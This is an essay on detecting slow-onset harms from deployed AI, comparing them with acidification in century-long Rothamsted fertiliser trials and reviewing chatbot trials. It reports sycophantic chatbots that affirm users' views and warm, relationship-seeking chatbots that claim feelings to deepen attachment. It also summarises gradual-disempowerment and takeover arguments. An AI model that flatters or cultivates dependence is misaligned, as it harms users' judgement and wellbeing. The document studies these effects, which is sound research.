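# Designing evaluations that detect slow-onset harms from deployed AI systems

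## What is a slow-onset harm?

A slow-onset harm is damage that appears, or becomes large enough to notice, only after long or repeated exposure. Smoking is a familiar example, since the cancers it causes usually appear after decades and cannot be traced to any one cigarette. Similarly, some fertilised fields yielded well for years while their soil turned acidic. Researchers now ask whether conversational AI can harm its users in a similar way. Developers test for single replies that are wrong or dangerous, but it is much harder to find out how several thousand acceptable replies affect a person over a year or two.

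Cumulative exposure is the total amount of use a person or group has had over time. Someone who asks an assistant twenty questions a day has asked 7,300 by the end of a year. Latency is the time between the start of exposure and the first detectable harm.

Pre-release evaluation is any test of an AI system before the public can use it. Post-deployment monitoring collects evidence about a system and its effects while people are using it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that pre-release tests mostly happen in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. To keep their task manageable, they limit monitoring to the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, leaving out societal indicators and broad economic trends. A monitoring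 programme with that scope could follow a system closely and still miss a slow change in a whole profession.

### Three ways for harm to arrive late

The simplest pattern is steady accumulation. Suppose a clerk uses an assistant to summarise contracts and checks every summary for mistakes. At first she misses 5% of them. Each week she trusts the summaries a little more, and the share she misses rises by 0.2 percentage points. If an examiner plants 100 mistakes, she will miss about five at the start, six after a month and fifteen after fifty weeks. The difference after a month is small enough to put down to chance. How long the rise takes to detect depends partly on how many mistakes the examiner plants. With 1,000, it would begin to stand out from chance after about three months.

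Harm can also go unnoticed while a buffer, or reserve, absorbs the damage. Suppose a company has ten engineers who can repair difficult faults and needs four of them for the faults its AI assistant can't handle. The assistant does all the routine repairs, so newcomers never learn the trade, and two of the ten leave each year. For three years the company still repairs every fault, even as the number of engineers falls to four. After the fourth year only two remain, and half the difficult faults go unrepaired. A chart of completed repairs would stay flat for three years before dropping sharply.

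In the remaining pattern, a rare event has the same small chance of happening at every use, so the number of events grows with exposure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each of *n* queries has the same chance *p* of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer about a drug dose once in a million queries. A tester who sends 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of seeing one. A user who sends twenty a day for a year has a 0.7% chance of receiving one, and a million such users will receive about 7,300 dangerous answers in total.

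The remedy depends on the pattern. For rare events, a bigger test can replace a longer one, because a million queries in an afternoon reveal as much as a million spread over a year, provided they resemble what real users send. For steady accumulation, more participants or a more sensitive test will shorten the wait, but participants still have to build up the exposure. Where a buffer hides the damage, adding companies to the study would not make the repair figures change before the fourth year, but counting the engineers who can still do the work would show the decline in the first year.

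### Trials, confounding and the size of an effect

A randomised trial is a study that assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. To learn whether a companion chatbot makes people lonelier, a researcher could recruit 1,000 volunteers, toss a coin to give each one either the chatbot or a word game, and have everyone fill in a loneliness questionnaire after some months. Some volunteers will lose a job or fall in love during the study, but random assignment spreads them across both groups, and does so more evenly when the groups are larger. If the groups' loneliness scores differ by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to study people's use of chatbots over time, counts this isolation of causes as a main advantage of trials over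 records of everyday use.

Confounding occurs when the effect under study is mixed with the effect of something else that varies with it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to use the assistant, or both. Comparing heavy users with light users cannot show which of these happened, because the two groups probably differed before they started using the assistant.

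Studies use many different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how much people's scores vary, and the effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD. If a loneliness questionnaire has an average of 50 and an SD of 10, and the chatbot group ends at 52 against 50 for the comparison group, the effect is 0.2 SD. For scores that follow a bell curve, that shift moves a person from the middle to about the 58th percentile. It also raises the share of people scoring above 70, who may be the ones in trouble, from 2.3% to 3.6%. When a harm develops slowly, its effect is even smaller at the start. An effect that grows by 0.02 SD a month is only 0.02 SD after the first month and 0.24 SD after a year, so a one-month trial would almost certainly not detect it.

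### Who is harmed, and what has changed

NIST's framework for managing AI risk lists harms to individuals, organisations and society, among others. In the repair company above, each remaining engineer may be as skilled as ever, so a study that tested them one by one would miss the harm to the organisation. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026), a paper on harms that work through human emotion, argues that harms at higher levels differ in kind from harms to individuals and are not simply their sum. It also adds a level for third parties, such as a friend or partner who never uses the chatbot but suffers when the user withdraws.

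In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) trace the effects of one kind of AI use on individuals, workplaces and society. A worker who hands tasks to an AI system gets more done. If the whole workplace does so, expectations of speed and volume may rise until workers need the AI to meet them, and fatigue and burnout may follow. Across a society, people who get answers on demand may learn less and so contribute less to shared knowledge. The evidence is weaker at each larger scale, and Denton and colleagues present the last step as other researchers' speculation.

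A slow-onset harm may reflect a change in the people, the AI system, or both. Developers replace models, and a system with memory gives different answers as it stores more about its user. People also change, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that even their goals shift over months. If the clerk misses more mistakes in December than she did in January, she may have grown less careful, or a new version of the assistant may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Retraining her would help in the first case but do little in the second. The two kinds of change can also influence each other, because a user's next question depends partly on the last reply.

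### Why scoring single answers misses such harms

Most safety tests of language models score a model's answer to a prompt. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that this method cannot capture what they call interaction harms, which are gradual changes in behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated use. Their example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the usual safety tests, but the student's decisions and emotional attachments slowly shift in a worrying direction.

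Ibrahim and colleagues criticise current tests on three grounds. First, the tests are static, so they miss small effects that compound, attachments that form over time, and model behaviour that emerges only after several exchanges. Second, they are designed for one universal user, although people differ in expertise and state of mind and models adapt to them. Third, they examine the text, when the harm lies in its effect on the reader. A test can show that a reply contains manipulative language without showing that anybody changed a decision because of it. This last problem seems the most serious, because longer test conversations would not solve it and somebody would still have to measure the effects on people. Ibrahim and colleagues still see a use for cheap tests that look for a certain model behaviour in the output alone, once experiments with people have tied that behaviour to a certain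 harm.

Mitchell and colleagues sort these effects into four classes. They call an effect longitudinal if it appears or becomes more pronounced only with longer use.

| Class | Effects | Why they arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective (feelings and relationships) | Attachment to the chatbot as if to a person; emotional reliance that displaces other people | Bonds strengthen as the system remembers more; social habits shift only under sustained use |
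| Cognitive (thinking and skill) | Loss of skills that users hand over to AI; misplaced trust in its answers | Skills fade through lack of practice, which no single session reveals; trust drifts as use becomes habit |
| Epistemic (beliefs and values) | Reinforced delusions; converging political or moral views; thinly spread persuasion; shifting goals | Small shifts compound, and each is too slight for a test of one session |
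| Clinical (mental health) | New or worsening mental illness; compulsive use | Escalation is visible only in the course of events over time |

Researchers can use the classification to decide where to look, but it doesn't include estimates of how common or large any of these effects are. Some of the research behind it predates chatbots, such as studies of how satellite navigation affects people's sense of direction.

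Mitchell and colleagues also illustrate how timing can change the meaning of identical words. A user who gives ten signs of depressive thoughts in one conversation may simply be curious or exploring the subject, but the same ten signs spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is about the same, so a model that estimates elapsed time from the amount of text cannot tell the cases apart. A tester who scores each weekly session alone would also miss the pattern, because each session contains only one mild remark. The example is an illustration, not a finding, and it is open to dispute, since ten such remarks in one evening might be a crisis. That interpretation also depends on timing, so a count of remarks alone cannot support it.

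Asking users whether they feel worse off may not reveal a slow-onset harm. Ifländer and colleagues argue that long exposure can alter the emotional responses by which people judge their own lives, so that they no longer notice what is missing. Immediate satisfaction is an even poorer guide. Developers train models partly on users' ratings of replies, on the assumption that what people prefer in the moment will also be good for them later. Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for this focus on immediate preferences and the accompanying neglect of longer-term consequences. For example, users may give a good rating to a reply that saves them effort or soothes a quarrel before any harm from it appears.

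Long use is not necessarily harmful. People also learn through repetition, and a useful adviser sometimes changes their minds. Li and colleagues point to studies in which people felt less lonely after talking to AI companions. They therefore ask researchers to name the adverse outcome and then examine its relation to AI use, instead of treating every change in a user as damage. They warn just as firmly against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its answers contained nothing unacceptable.

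### The society-level version

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of slow harm to whole societies. It considers how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Its accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could wear down the resilience of economies, political institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes collapse. This is the buffer pattern on a very large scale. The usual account instead involves a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. The paper's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and loss of rights reinforce one another.

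*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any collapse. It argues that these systems serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, the systems depend less on people, and people have less influence over them. Changes in one system can then drive changes in the others, for instance when companies turn economic power into political influence. Growth and public services might look excellent throughout, which would mask the loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) links this to individual use, suggesting that work at odds with human values could spread if the teams of people and AI producing it outcompete people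 working alone.

Both accounts, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, are arguments rather than measurements. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would not organise against their own decline. This slightly overstates the problem. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and culture could check one another, but reply that using one to correct another may only move the problem. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Still, neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how strong resistance would be relative to the pressures it must stop, and the disagreement stays open without such an estimate. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that might help, including AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems.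 They concede that it is difficult to measure how well states, markets and culture still serve people, because there is often no external reference point for comparison.

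## What did the century-long field trials reveal?

Agriculture has the longest-running experiments in which a slow-onset harm came to light, though the people who began them were looking for something else. In the autumn of 1843 John Bennet Lawes sowed winter wheat in Broadbalk, a field on his Rothamsted estate in Hertfordshire, England. The year before, he had patented a process for making superphosphate, an early factory-made fertiliser, and he used part of the profits to pay for his experiments. According to Poulton, Johnston and colleagues in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, Lawes and his partner, the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert, wanted to know how much grain such land could yield, how long it could sustain that yield, which constituents of the soil would run out first, and whether the results would apply to other farms, but the questions listed there do not include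 soil acidity.

Ploughmen already worked the field in strips about 300 metres long, and Lawes gave each strip a different treatment. One strip got nothing, and another got 35 tonnes of farmyard manure per hectare every year. Most of the rest got minerals such as phosphorus and potassium, with or without nitrogen in the form of ammonium salts or sodium nitrate. After eight years of adjustments, Lawes and Gilbert fixed most of the treatments, and wheat has grown on all or part of the field every year since. Staff weigh the harvest from the strips every year. The soil was sampled much less often, with only seven major samplings before 1950, from 1865 to 1944, and some of them left out part of the field.

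Park Grass followed in 1856, on old pasture. *Why do we make changes to the long-term experiments at Rothamsted?* (Poulton, Powlson and colleagues, 2024) explains that its purpose was to find the best way of growing more hay. Lawes and Gilbert compared manures and fertilisers there too, and within a few years they saw that the treatments were changing which plants grew, so they began to survey the species as well as weigh the hay. In 1876, with their advice, trials of continuous wheat and barley began on sandy soil at Woburn, 30 km away. They repeated much of Rothamsted's work on heavier land.

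### How chalk hides the damage

When a farmer spreads an ammonium salt, soil bacteria convert the ammonium to nitrate. As Qaswar, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction of liming and long-term fertilization increased crop yield*, explain, each unit of ammonium releases two hydrogen ions in the process, and hydrogen ions are what make a soil acid:

NH₄⁺ + 2O₂ → NO₃⁻ + H₂O + 2H⁺

Chalk, which is mostly calcium carbonate, neutralises the acid:

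CaCO₃ + 2H⁺ → Ca²⁺ + H₂O + CO₂

The carbon dioxide escapes, the calcium can wash away in the rain, and there is a little less chalk than before. Sodium nitrate doesn't go through the acid-producing step because its nitrogen is already nitrate.

On the pH scale of acidity, 7 is neutral, lower numbers are more acid, and each whole step is a tenfold difference. While the soil contains enough chalk, its pH stays near 8, however much acid the fertiliser has produced. Once the chalk has gone, the pH falls, and below about 5 aluminium begins to dissolve out of the clay and can poison roots. The threshold can be seen at Rothamsted on a strip of land 200 metres long and 3 metres wide, where uneven chalking in the past left the soil at pH 8 at one end and below 4.5 at the other. Staff sow wheat along the whole strip in most years, and it dies out where the pH reaches about 4.5 to 5.

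The chalk on Broadbalk came from earlier farming, not from the experiment. For generations, local chalk drawers had dug it from pits and spread it on the fields to improve yields. In their Broadbalk review, Poulton and colleagues estimate that the field may have received 250 tonnes per hectare before the experiment started, probably spread unevenly.

The size of such a buffer and its yearly loss give a rough estimate of how long it lasts. The top 23 centimetres of soil on Broadbalk's fertilised strips weigh about 2.88 million kg per hectare. If 3% of that is calcium carbonate, the reserve is about 86 tonnes per hectare. Bolton (1972), in *Changes in magnesium and calcium in soils of the Broadbalk wheat experiment*, put the yearly loss at 5 to 8 hundredweight per acre, or about 630 to 1,000 kg per hectare.

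- At the faster rate: 86,000 kg ÷ 1,000 kg a year = 86 years.
- At the slower rate: 86,000 kg ÷ 630 kg a year = about 137 years.

The starting reserve of chalk matters as much as the rate of loss. Samples taken from the unfertilised strip in 1865 contained 2.6% to 6.8% chalk (calcium carbonate). At the faster rate, the chalk would last 75 years in the poorest spots and nearly 200 in the richest, so damage could begin more than a century apart in two patches of the same field, even with the same fertiliser and weather.

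This sum illustrates the delay but doesn't test the theory, because Bolton estimated the losses from Broadbalk's own soil. The chemistry gives a partial check. By weight, the two reactions use about 7.1 kg of calcium carbonate for every kilogram of ammonium nitrogen, the same ratio Rothamsted used when it later began replacing the chalk. The largest dose on Broadbalk before 1968 was 144 kg of nitrogen, which would use about 1,030 kg of chalk a year, close to the top of Bolton's range. This agreement slightly overstates the support for the theory. The unfertilised strip also lost chalk, partly to acid from the air, and crops can restore some alkalinity as they take up nitrate, so the fertiliser's share of the loss was probably smaller.

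### A hundred years at Broadbalk, ten at Woburn

By 1944 a few parts of Broadbalk had no free calcium carbonate left in the topsoil, and the pH there was as low as 5.2 to 5.5. Ten pH readings along the strip with the most ammonium ranged from 6.1 to 8.1 and averaged 7.3, which would not concern a wheat farmer. Harm should appear first in the places with the least calcium carbonate, but the average concealed their lower pH.

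Wheat in the worst patches began to show symptoms in the early 1950s, and from the 1955 harvest Rothamsted's staff applied chalk where the soil needed it. Johnston and Chater (1975), in *Experiments Made on Stackyard Field, Woburn, 1876-1974*, note that crops failed at this time on Broadbalk and on a neighbouring barley experiment, after about a hundred years of ammonium sulphate. Yet Lawes and Gilbert had evidence of the process by 1881. Their analyses of water from Broadbalk's drains showed that ammonium salts increased the loss of calcium from the soil. At that time the soil still had plenty of chalk, and nobody had noticed any harm to the crops.

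Woburn's soil contained little free carbonate when the trials began, and its pH was already 6.1. Under ammonium sulphate, the pH fell by 0.6 in the first twelve years. Wheat and barley yields began to fall after ten years, and by 1898 there had been several crop failures. Glendining (2022), in *Woburn Continuous Wheat Experiment yields 1877-1926*, describes the decline on the ammonium plots as marked within 20 years. The harm therefore appeared in roughly a tenth to a fifth of the time it took at Broadbalk. The lack of chalk is the obvious explanation for most of the difference, though Woburn's sandier soil may also have contributed.

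Identifying the cause of the damage took longer than noticing it. J. A. Voelcker, the chemist who studied the failures, knew that the soil was short of lime but could not at first tell whether the plants lacked lime as a nutrient or were suffering from acid. He grew crops in pots of Woburn soil and concluded that acidity was to blame, but he still couldn't work out what had made the soil acid. The soil record could not have helped him much because, according to Rothamsted Research's *Woburn Continuous Wheat Experiment*, staff sampled every wheat plot in 1888 but only selected plots from then until 1927, when they sampled them all again.

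Liming began in 1897 or 1898, depending on the account, and the accounts also differ on whether it worked. Johnston and Chater report that grain and straw yields rose in the first harvest after treatment. Poulton and colleagues, in their paper on changes to the experiments, write that yields did not recover. Both can be true if lime raised yields without restoring them to their earlier level. The doses were small and did little to stop the long fall in pH. Cereal cyst nematodes, tiny worms that attack roots, can also build up when farmers grow cereals year after year on light soil, and Poulton and colleagues think, in retrospect, that these worms probably reduced the Woburn yields too. Anyone who had tested the acid theory only by whether lime restored the old yields might have wrongly rejected it.

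Johnston and Chater report that the unfertilised plots at Woburn also turned acid. Their pH fell from 5.3 in 1876 to about 4.6 in 1932, measured by a method that gives slightly lower values than the usual one. On the wheat plots with ammonium sulphate, pH had fallen to 4.0 by 1927. A researcher who only compared the fertilised plots before and after would have blamed the fertiliser for the whole drop of 1.3, even though pH fell roughly half as much without any fertiliser.

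The damage also continued after the exposure ended. Nobody spread fertiliser on these plots after 1926, and for most of the next 27 years they lay fallow. The unfertilised plots barely changed, but those that had received ammonium sulphate fell from pH 4.0 to 3.7 on the wheat site and from 4.4 to 3.9 on the barley site. Johnston and Chater call this unexpected.

None of this comes from randomised trials. Lawes and Gilbert gave most treatments a single strip and did not place the strips at random, which was normal at the time, so a difference between two strips could reflect a difference in the ground. That is unlikely, because the strips are large and the trends long. Better evidence came from liming trials that Rothamsted set up at both sites in 1962, on acid land that had never had lime, with four rates of chalk assigned to plots at random. Holland, White and colleagues (2019), in *Yield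 responses of arable crops to liming*, analysed the results up to 1996 for nine kinds of crop. Most yielded more as the pH rose, with potatoes and oats the exceptions. Because the soil was already acid, the trials could show the effect of acidity on crops directly, without waiting for a buffer to run out.

### What the hay did not show

On Park Grass the form of nitrogen made an even bigger difference, though the researchers needed a century to separate it from other effects. From 1903 they gave chalk to half of most plots every fourth year, but it wasn't enough. Over the next 45 to 60 years the plots with ammonium sulphate kept getting more acid, even on the chalked halves, while those with sodium nitrate did not. Comparisons of the two fertilisers were therefore confounded by a difference in acidity that the fertilisers themselves had caused. In 1965 the researchers divided most plots into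 four. They have since used chalk to hold three of the quarters at pH 7, 6 and 5, and left the fourth unchalked.

The table shows measurements by Poulton and colleagues from 2010 to 2012. All the plots also received phosphorus, potassium and other minerals, and those given nitrogen received 96 kg per hectare a year.

| Nitrogen | Chalk | Soil pH | Yield (tonnes of dry matter per hectare) | Plant species |
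|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium sulphate | None | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Ammonium sulphate | To hold pH 7 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 23 |
| Sodium nitrate | None | 6.0 | 6.3 | 22 |
| Sodium nitrate | To hold pH 7 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 25 |
| Ammonium sulphate until 1989, then none | None | 4.1 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Ammonium sulphate until 1989, then none | To hold pH 7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 30 |

Without chalk, the ammonium plot produced 35% less hay than its chalked neighbour and was down to three species, while the chalked quarter had 23. A farmer who only weighed the hay would have missed most of the damage. Sodium nitrate did almost as well without chalk as with it, so the acid caused the damage, not the nitrogen itself.

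The last two rows show what happened when the researchers stopped giving nitrogen to half of the ammonium plot. Yields held up fairly well where chalk had kept the soil neutral, but on the acid soil they were only a third of those on the neighbouring quarter that still got ammonium sulphate. Clover and other legumes, which can take nitrogen from the air, might have replaced the missing nitrogen, but the soil was still too acid for most of them after twenty years.

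This makes it hard to measure harm by removing the suspected cause. On the acid ground, such a trial would correctly show that hay yields depended heavily on the fertiliser, but readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fertiliser had improved the land. A company that took an AI assistant away from staff who had lost the skill it replaced might see a similar drop in output and conclude that the assistant had been good for them.

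### A faster decline in southern China

The trial at Qiyang, in Hunan province, began in 1990 on soil with a pH of 5.7, which therefore had almost no reserve of chalk. Researchers there grow wheat and maize in the same year and supply nitrogen as urea, which soil microbes turn into ammonium and then nitrate. Qaswar and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2018 fully fertilised soil averaged about pH 4.3, compared with 5.8 for unfertilised soil. Plots given the same fertiliser plus quicklime, applied in 2010 and 2014, averaged about 5.1 and yielded two and a half times as much wheat as plots given the fertiliser alone. The trial had only two true replicates of each treatment, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

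Even after more than two decades of acid damage, the fertilised plots without lime still gave about three times as much wheat as the unfertilised ones. The harm showed up only in comparison with plots that had both fertiliser and lime. Studies of AI face the same choice of comparison group. People who use an assistant may well outperform people who have none, but still do worse than they would if they used it in a way that kept their skills up.

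Yields at Qiyang also fell over time. *Contributions of Climate and Soil Properties to Wheat and Maize Yield* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2021) covers 20 years of this trial and two others in China. Wheat and maize yields declined significantly under nitrogen fertiliser alone, but they also declined on the unfertilised plots. Yields rose at all three sites under fertiliser combined with manure. Under full mineral fertiliser, they rose at the other two sites but not at Qiyang.

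All three places also warmed during those years, which makes it harder to say how much of any change came from the soil. When Wei and colleagues left climate out of their analysis, soil properties accounted for 54% of the variation in maize yields at Qiyang. When they included it, the figure dropped to 25%. Both figures are statistical attributions rather than experimental results, so I would not rely on either, but they suggest that much of a long trend can come from something nobody was testing. The two Qiyang papers also disagree about the unfertilised soil. Wei and colleagues report that its pH fell, while Qaswar and colleagues report an average pH that is about the same as the starting value.

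Soils have also acidified outside Qiyang. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Long-Term Application of Nitrogen Fertilizer on Soil Acidification*, combined 115 Chinese studies and found that nitrogen fertiliser lowered soil pH by 15% on average. For a soil at pH 6.5, that would be a drop of about one unit, or about ten times the acidity.

### Harms that never came

A long trial can also show that a suspected harm hasn't occurred. Lawes and Gilbert wondered how soon the land would wear out, and on Broadbalk it hasn't. Wheat grown there without fertiliser or manure still yielded about a tonne per hectare in the mid-twentieth century, much as it had in earlier years. On the manured and well-fertilised strips, yields doubled to more than 5 tonnes after 1968, mainly because of a new short-strawed variety, and the best yields now exceed 12 tonnes in some years.

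By the 1920s, weeds had sharply reduced yields on every treatment at Broadbalk. Someone looking only at the harvest figures might have concluded that continuous wheat was finally ruining the soil. The field had depended on large gangs of men with hoes, but many did not come back from the First World War, and others left for better wages in the towns. Yields recovered after Rothamsted began leaving parts of the field unsown in turn to kill the weeds.

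The trial also provided evidence against a more recent claim. In papers published in 2007 and 2009, researchers argued that nitrogen fertiliser depletes the organic matter in soil, which would be a serious slow-onset harm. But where staff raised the nitrogen dose on Broadbalk in 1968 and 1985, the topsoil gained 0.13 to 0.43 tonnes of organic carbon per hectare a year, because bigger crops left more roots and stubble behind. The Broadbalk review by Poulton and colleagues concludes that these results firmly refute the claim, and many other long trials around the world have shown a similar small increase.

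These good results come from a field that people looked after. Without chalk, wheat would eventually have stopped growing on some of the plots. High yields also don't prove that the soil is healthy, since a better variety can raise the harvest while the soil gets worse. Broadbalk shows that farmers can use these fertilisers for well over a century if somebody keeps checking the soil and replaces what it loses.

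### Where the parallel with AI fails

Lawes decided which strip got which fertiliser, whereas people mostly decide for themselves whether to use an AI system and how much. A strip of land also stays in the experiment, and if its wheat fails, a low yield is recorded. But a student who falls behind while relying on an AI tutor may drop the course and disappear from the study. This loss of participants, called attrition, can remove the cases the study was set up to find.

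Keeping treatments apart is also easier in a field, though even there it took some effort. Within a year of starting, Lawes or Gilbert realised it was a mistake to put the unfertilised strip right next to the manured one, and they put a wide path between them. Ploughing still dragged soil across. In 1990, researchers sampled three strips every 30 cm and found that phosphorus had moved about a metre into the neighbouring strips, but the middle of each was unaffected and could be sampled reliably. People in a study of AI talk to one another, share work and copy each other's habits, so researchers have no equivalent of that unaffected middle to sample.

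Broadbalk still has its unfertilised strip after 180 years. It would be very hard to find a group of people willing to go without AI for even a few years, and those who were willing would probably be unusual. They would also still come across AI in search results and their colleagues' documents. Broadbalk's control strip was contaminated in a similar way, but more slowly. Air pollution raised the nitrogen that fell on the field from about 10 kg per hectare a year in the 1880s to about 45 kg in the 1980s, close to the experiment's smallest fertiliser dose of 48 kg. By then the strip was in effect receiving some fertiliser, although wheat could not use all the nitrogen from the air.

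There are also ethical limits on experiments with people. Poulton and colleagues have visited long trials abroad where more than half the plots were bare because the soil had become too acid for the crop, but the managers kept applying the treatments because they were the original ones. They object that further years of failed harvests teach nothing. With human participants, researchers have to intervene much earlier, when they see serious harm developing, so they never learn how bad it would have become. Unlike fields, people may also respond to the harm themselves. For example, a clerk who notices that she is missing mistakes can start checking more carefully.

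The difference that matters most for study design is probably how well the buffer can be measured. Chalk can be weighed, and its yearly loss is known to within a factor of two. Some human reserves can also be counted, such as the engineers who can still repair a difficult fault. But nobody knows how large a reserve of judgement or attention a person starts with, or how fast using AI draws it down, if it does so at all. The figure of 86 years for Broadbalk came from dividing the reserve by its yearly loss. Without both numbers for people, researchers cannot calculate in advance how long a study would have to run.

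## What have trials found after weeks of AI use?

Most randomised trials of how AI affects relationships, dependence and wellbeing have lasted less than five weeks. That is too short to see a reserve run out, but it can show whether an effect is growing or fading from week to week. Researchers have usually given people a chatbot and asked them to use it on a schedule. In a deactivation experiment, they instead take a technology away from people who already use it and measure what changes.

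### A chatbot at five levels of warmth

In the largest of these trials, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, claim to have feelings and try to get closer to the user. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while it writes. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold in each pair, so that adding it made the chatbot warmer and subtracting it made the chatbot colder. They multiplied the vector by 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 to make five versions of the chatbot, and randomly assigned each person to one.

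Kirk and colleagues tested five strengths of warmth, which let them draw a dose-response curve. A trial with one warm and one cold version can show that warmth matters, but not whether more warmth has more effect. Engagement, attachment and the wish for AI companionship in future all peaked at a setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where participants seem to have found the chatbot too warm. Comparing only the two extremes would therefore have understated the effect of moderate warmth, which is what people mostly encounter. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models, the median model released in 2025 matched a setting of about 0.3.

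This trial varied the strength of the chatbot's manner but gave everyone the same schedule, so the dose-response curve doesn't show what happens when people use a chatbot more.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions led the cold ones by 11 points in the first session but by only 4 in the twentieth. Novelty wearing off would explain only about half of this change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 a session, or nearly 4 points. Participants never rated the warm versions as more helpful. A developer who chose between the versions after a single day would have overestimated how much people would prefer the warm one a month later, which supports Denton and colleagues' concern about training on immediate preferences.

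By contrast, one measure of attachment rose. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. The average rating was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it is hard to separate growing attachment from sadness about the ending. Sadness also rose faster with the warm versions. The ending doesn't explain that difference as easily, because all participants faced it, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot with each week.

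Besides using questionnaires, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% accepted. To see what repetition added, the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, or roughly 44% against 28%. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to one session or twenty, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the people.

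The evidence on future plans is a little better. Both trials randomly assigned people to a warm or a cold version of the AI. After a month of use, people with the warm version rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship than people with the cold one. Among people who had only a single session, the difference a month later was about 1 point and could easily have been due to chance.

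Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependence. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each person's two trends, so a slight drop in liking combined with a slight rise in sadness counts as a case. The pattern might be a useful warning sign, but it is far from a diagnosis of addiction.

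None of this measurably affected people's health. Emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) differed by 0.00 SD between the warm and cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health (loneliness and contact with others) differed by 0.04 SD, which was also consistent with no effect. These estimates are precise partly because few people dropped out. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the trial, and dropout did not differ between versions.

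The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to talk about their feelings and personal lives and the other half to debate British politics. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD lower in the personal group than in the political group. Either the personal conversations did harm or the political ones did good. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the political ones did good, but that comparison was not randomised, and this reading is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. The randomised evidence supports the narrower claim that a warm chatbot did no more good for people's health than a cold one.

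Half the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed, and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had little effect on anything else. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied this more directly. For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot that had either no personal information, a memory of the earlier sessions, or a profile based on a long questionnaire. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of five days of AI use from the effect of five days of surveys. It also excluded anyone who missed a session. Neither trial rules out a slower effect, because a chatbot has much less to remember after a few weeks than after a year.

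### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

A chatbot can also win people over by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever view they expressed. Others got a neutral one that took no side, a challenging one that argued back, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics on which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

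People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.2 SD. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so any change was in how they felt about that time.

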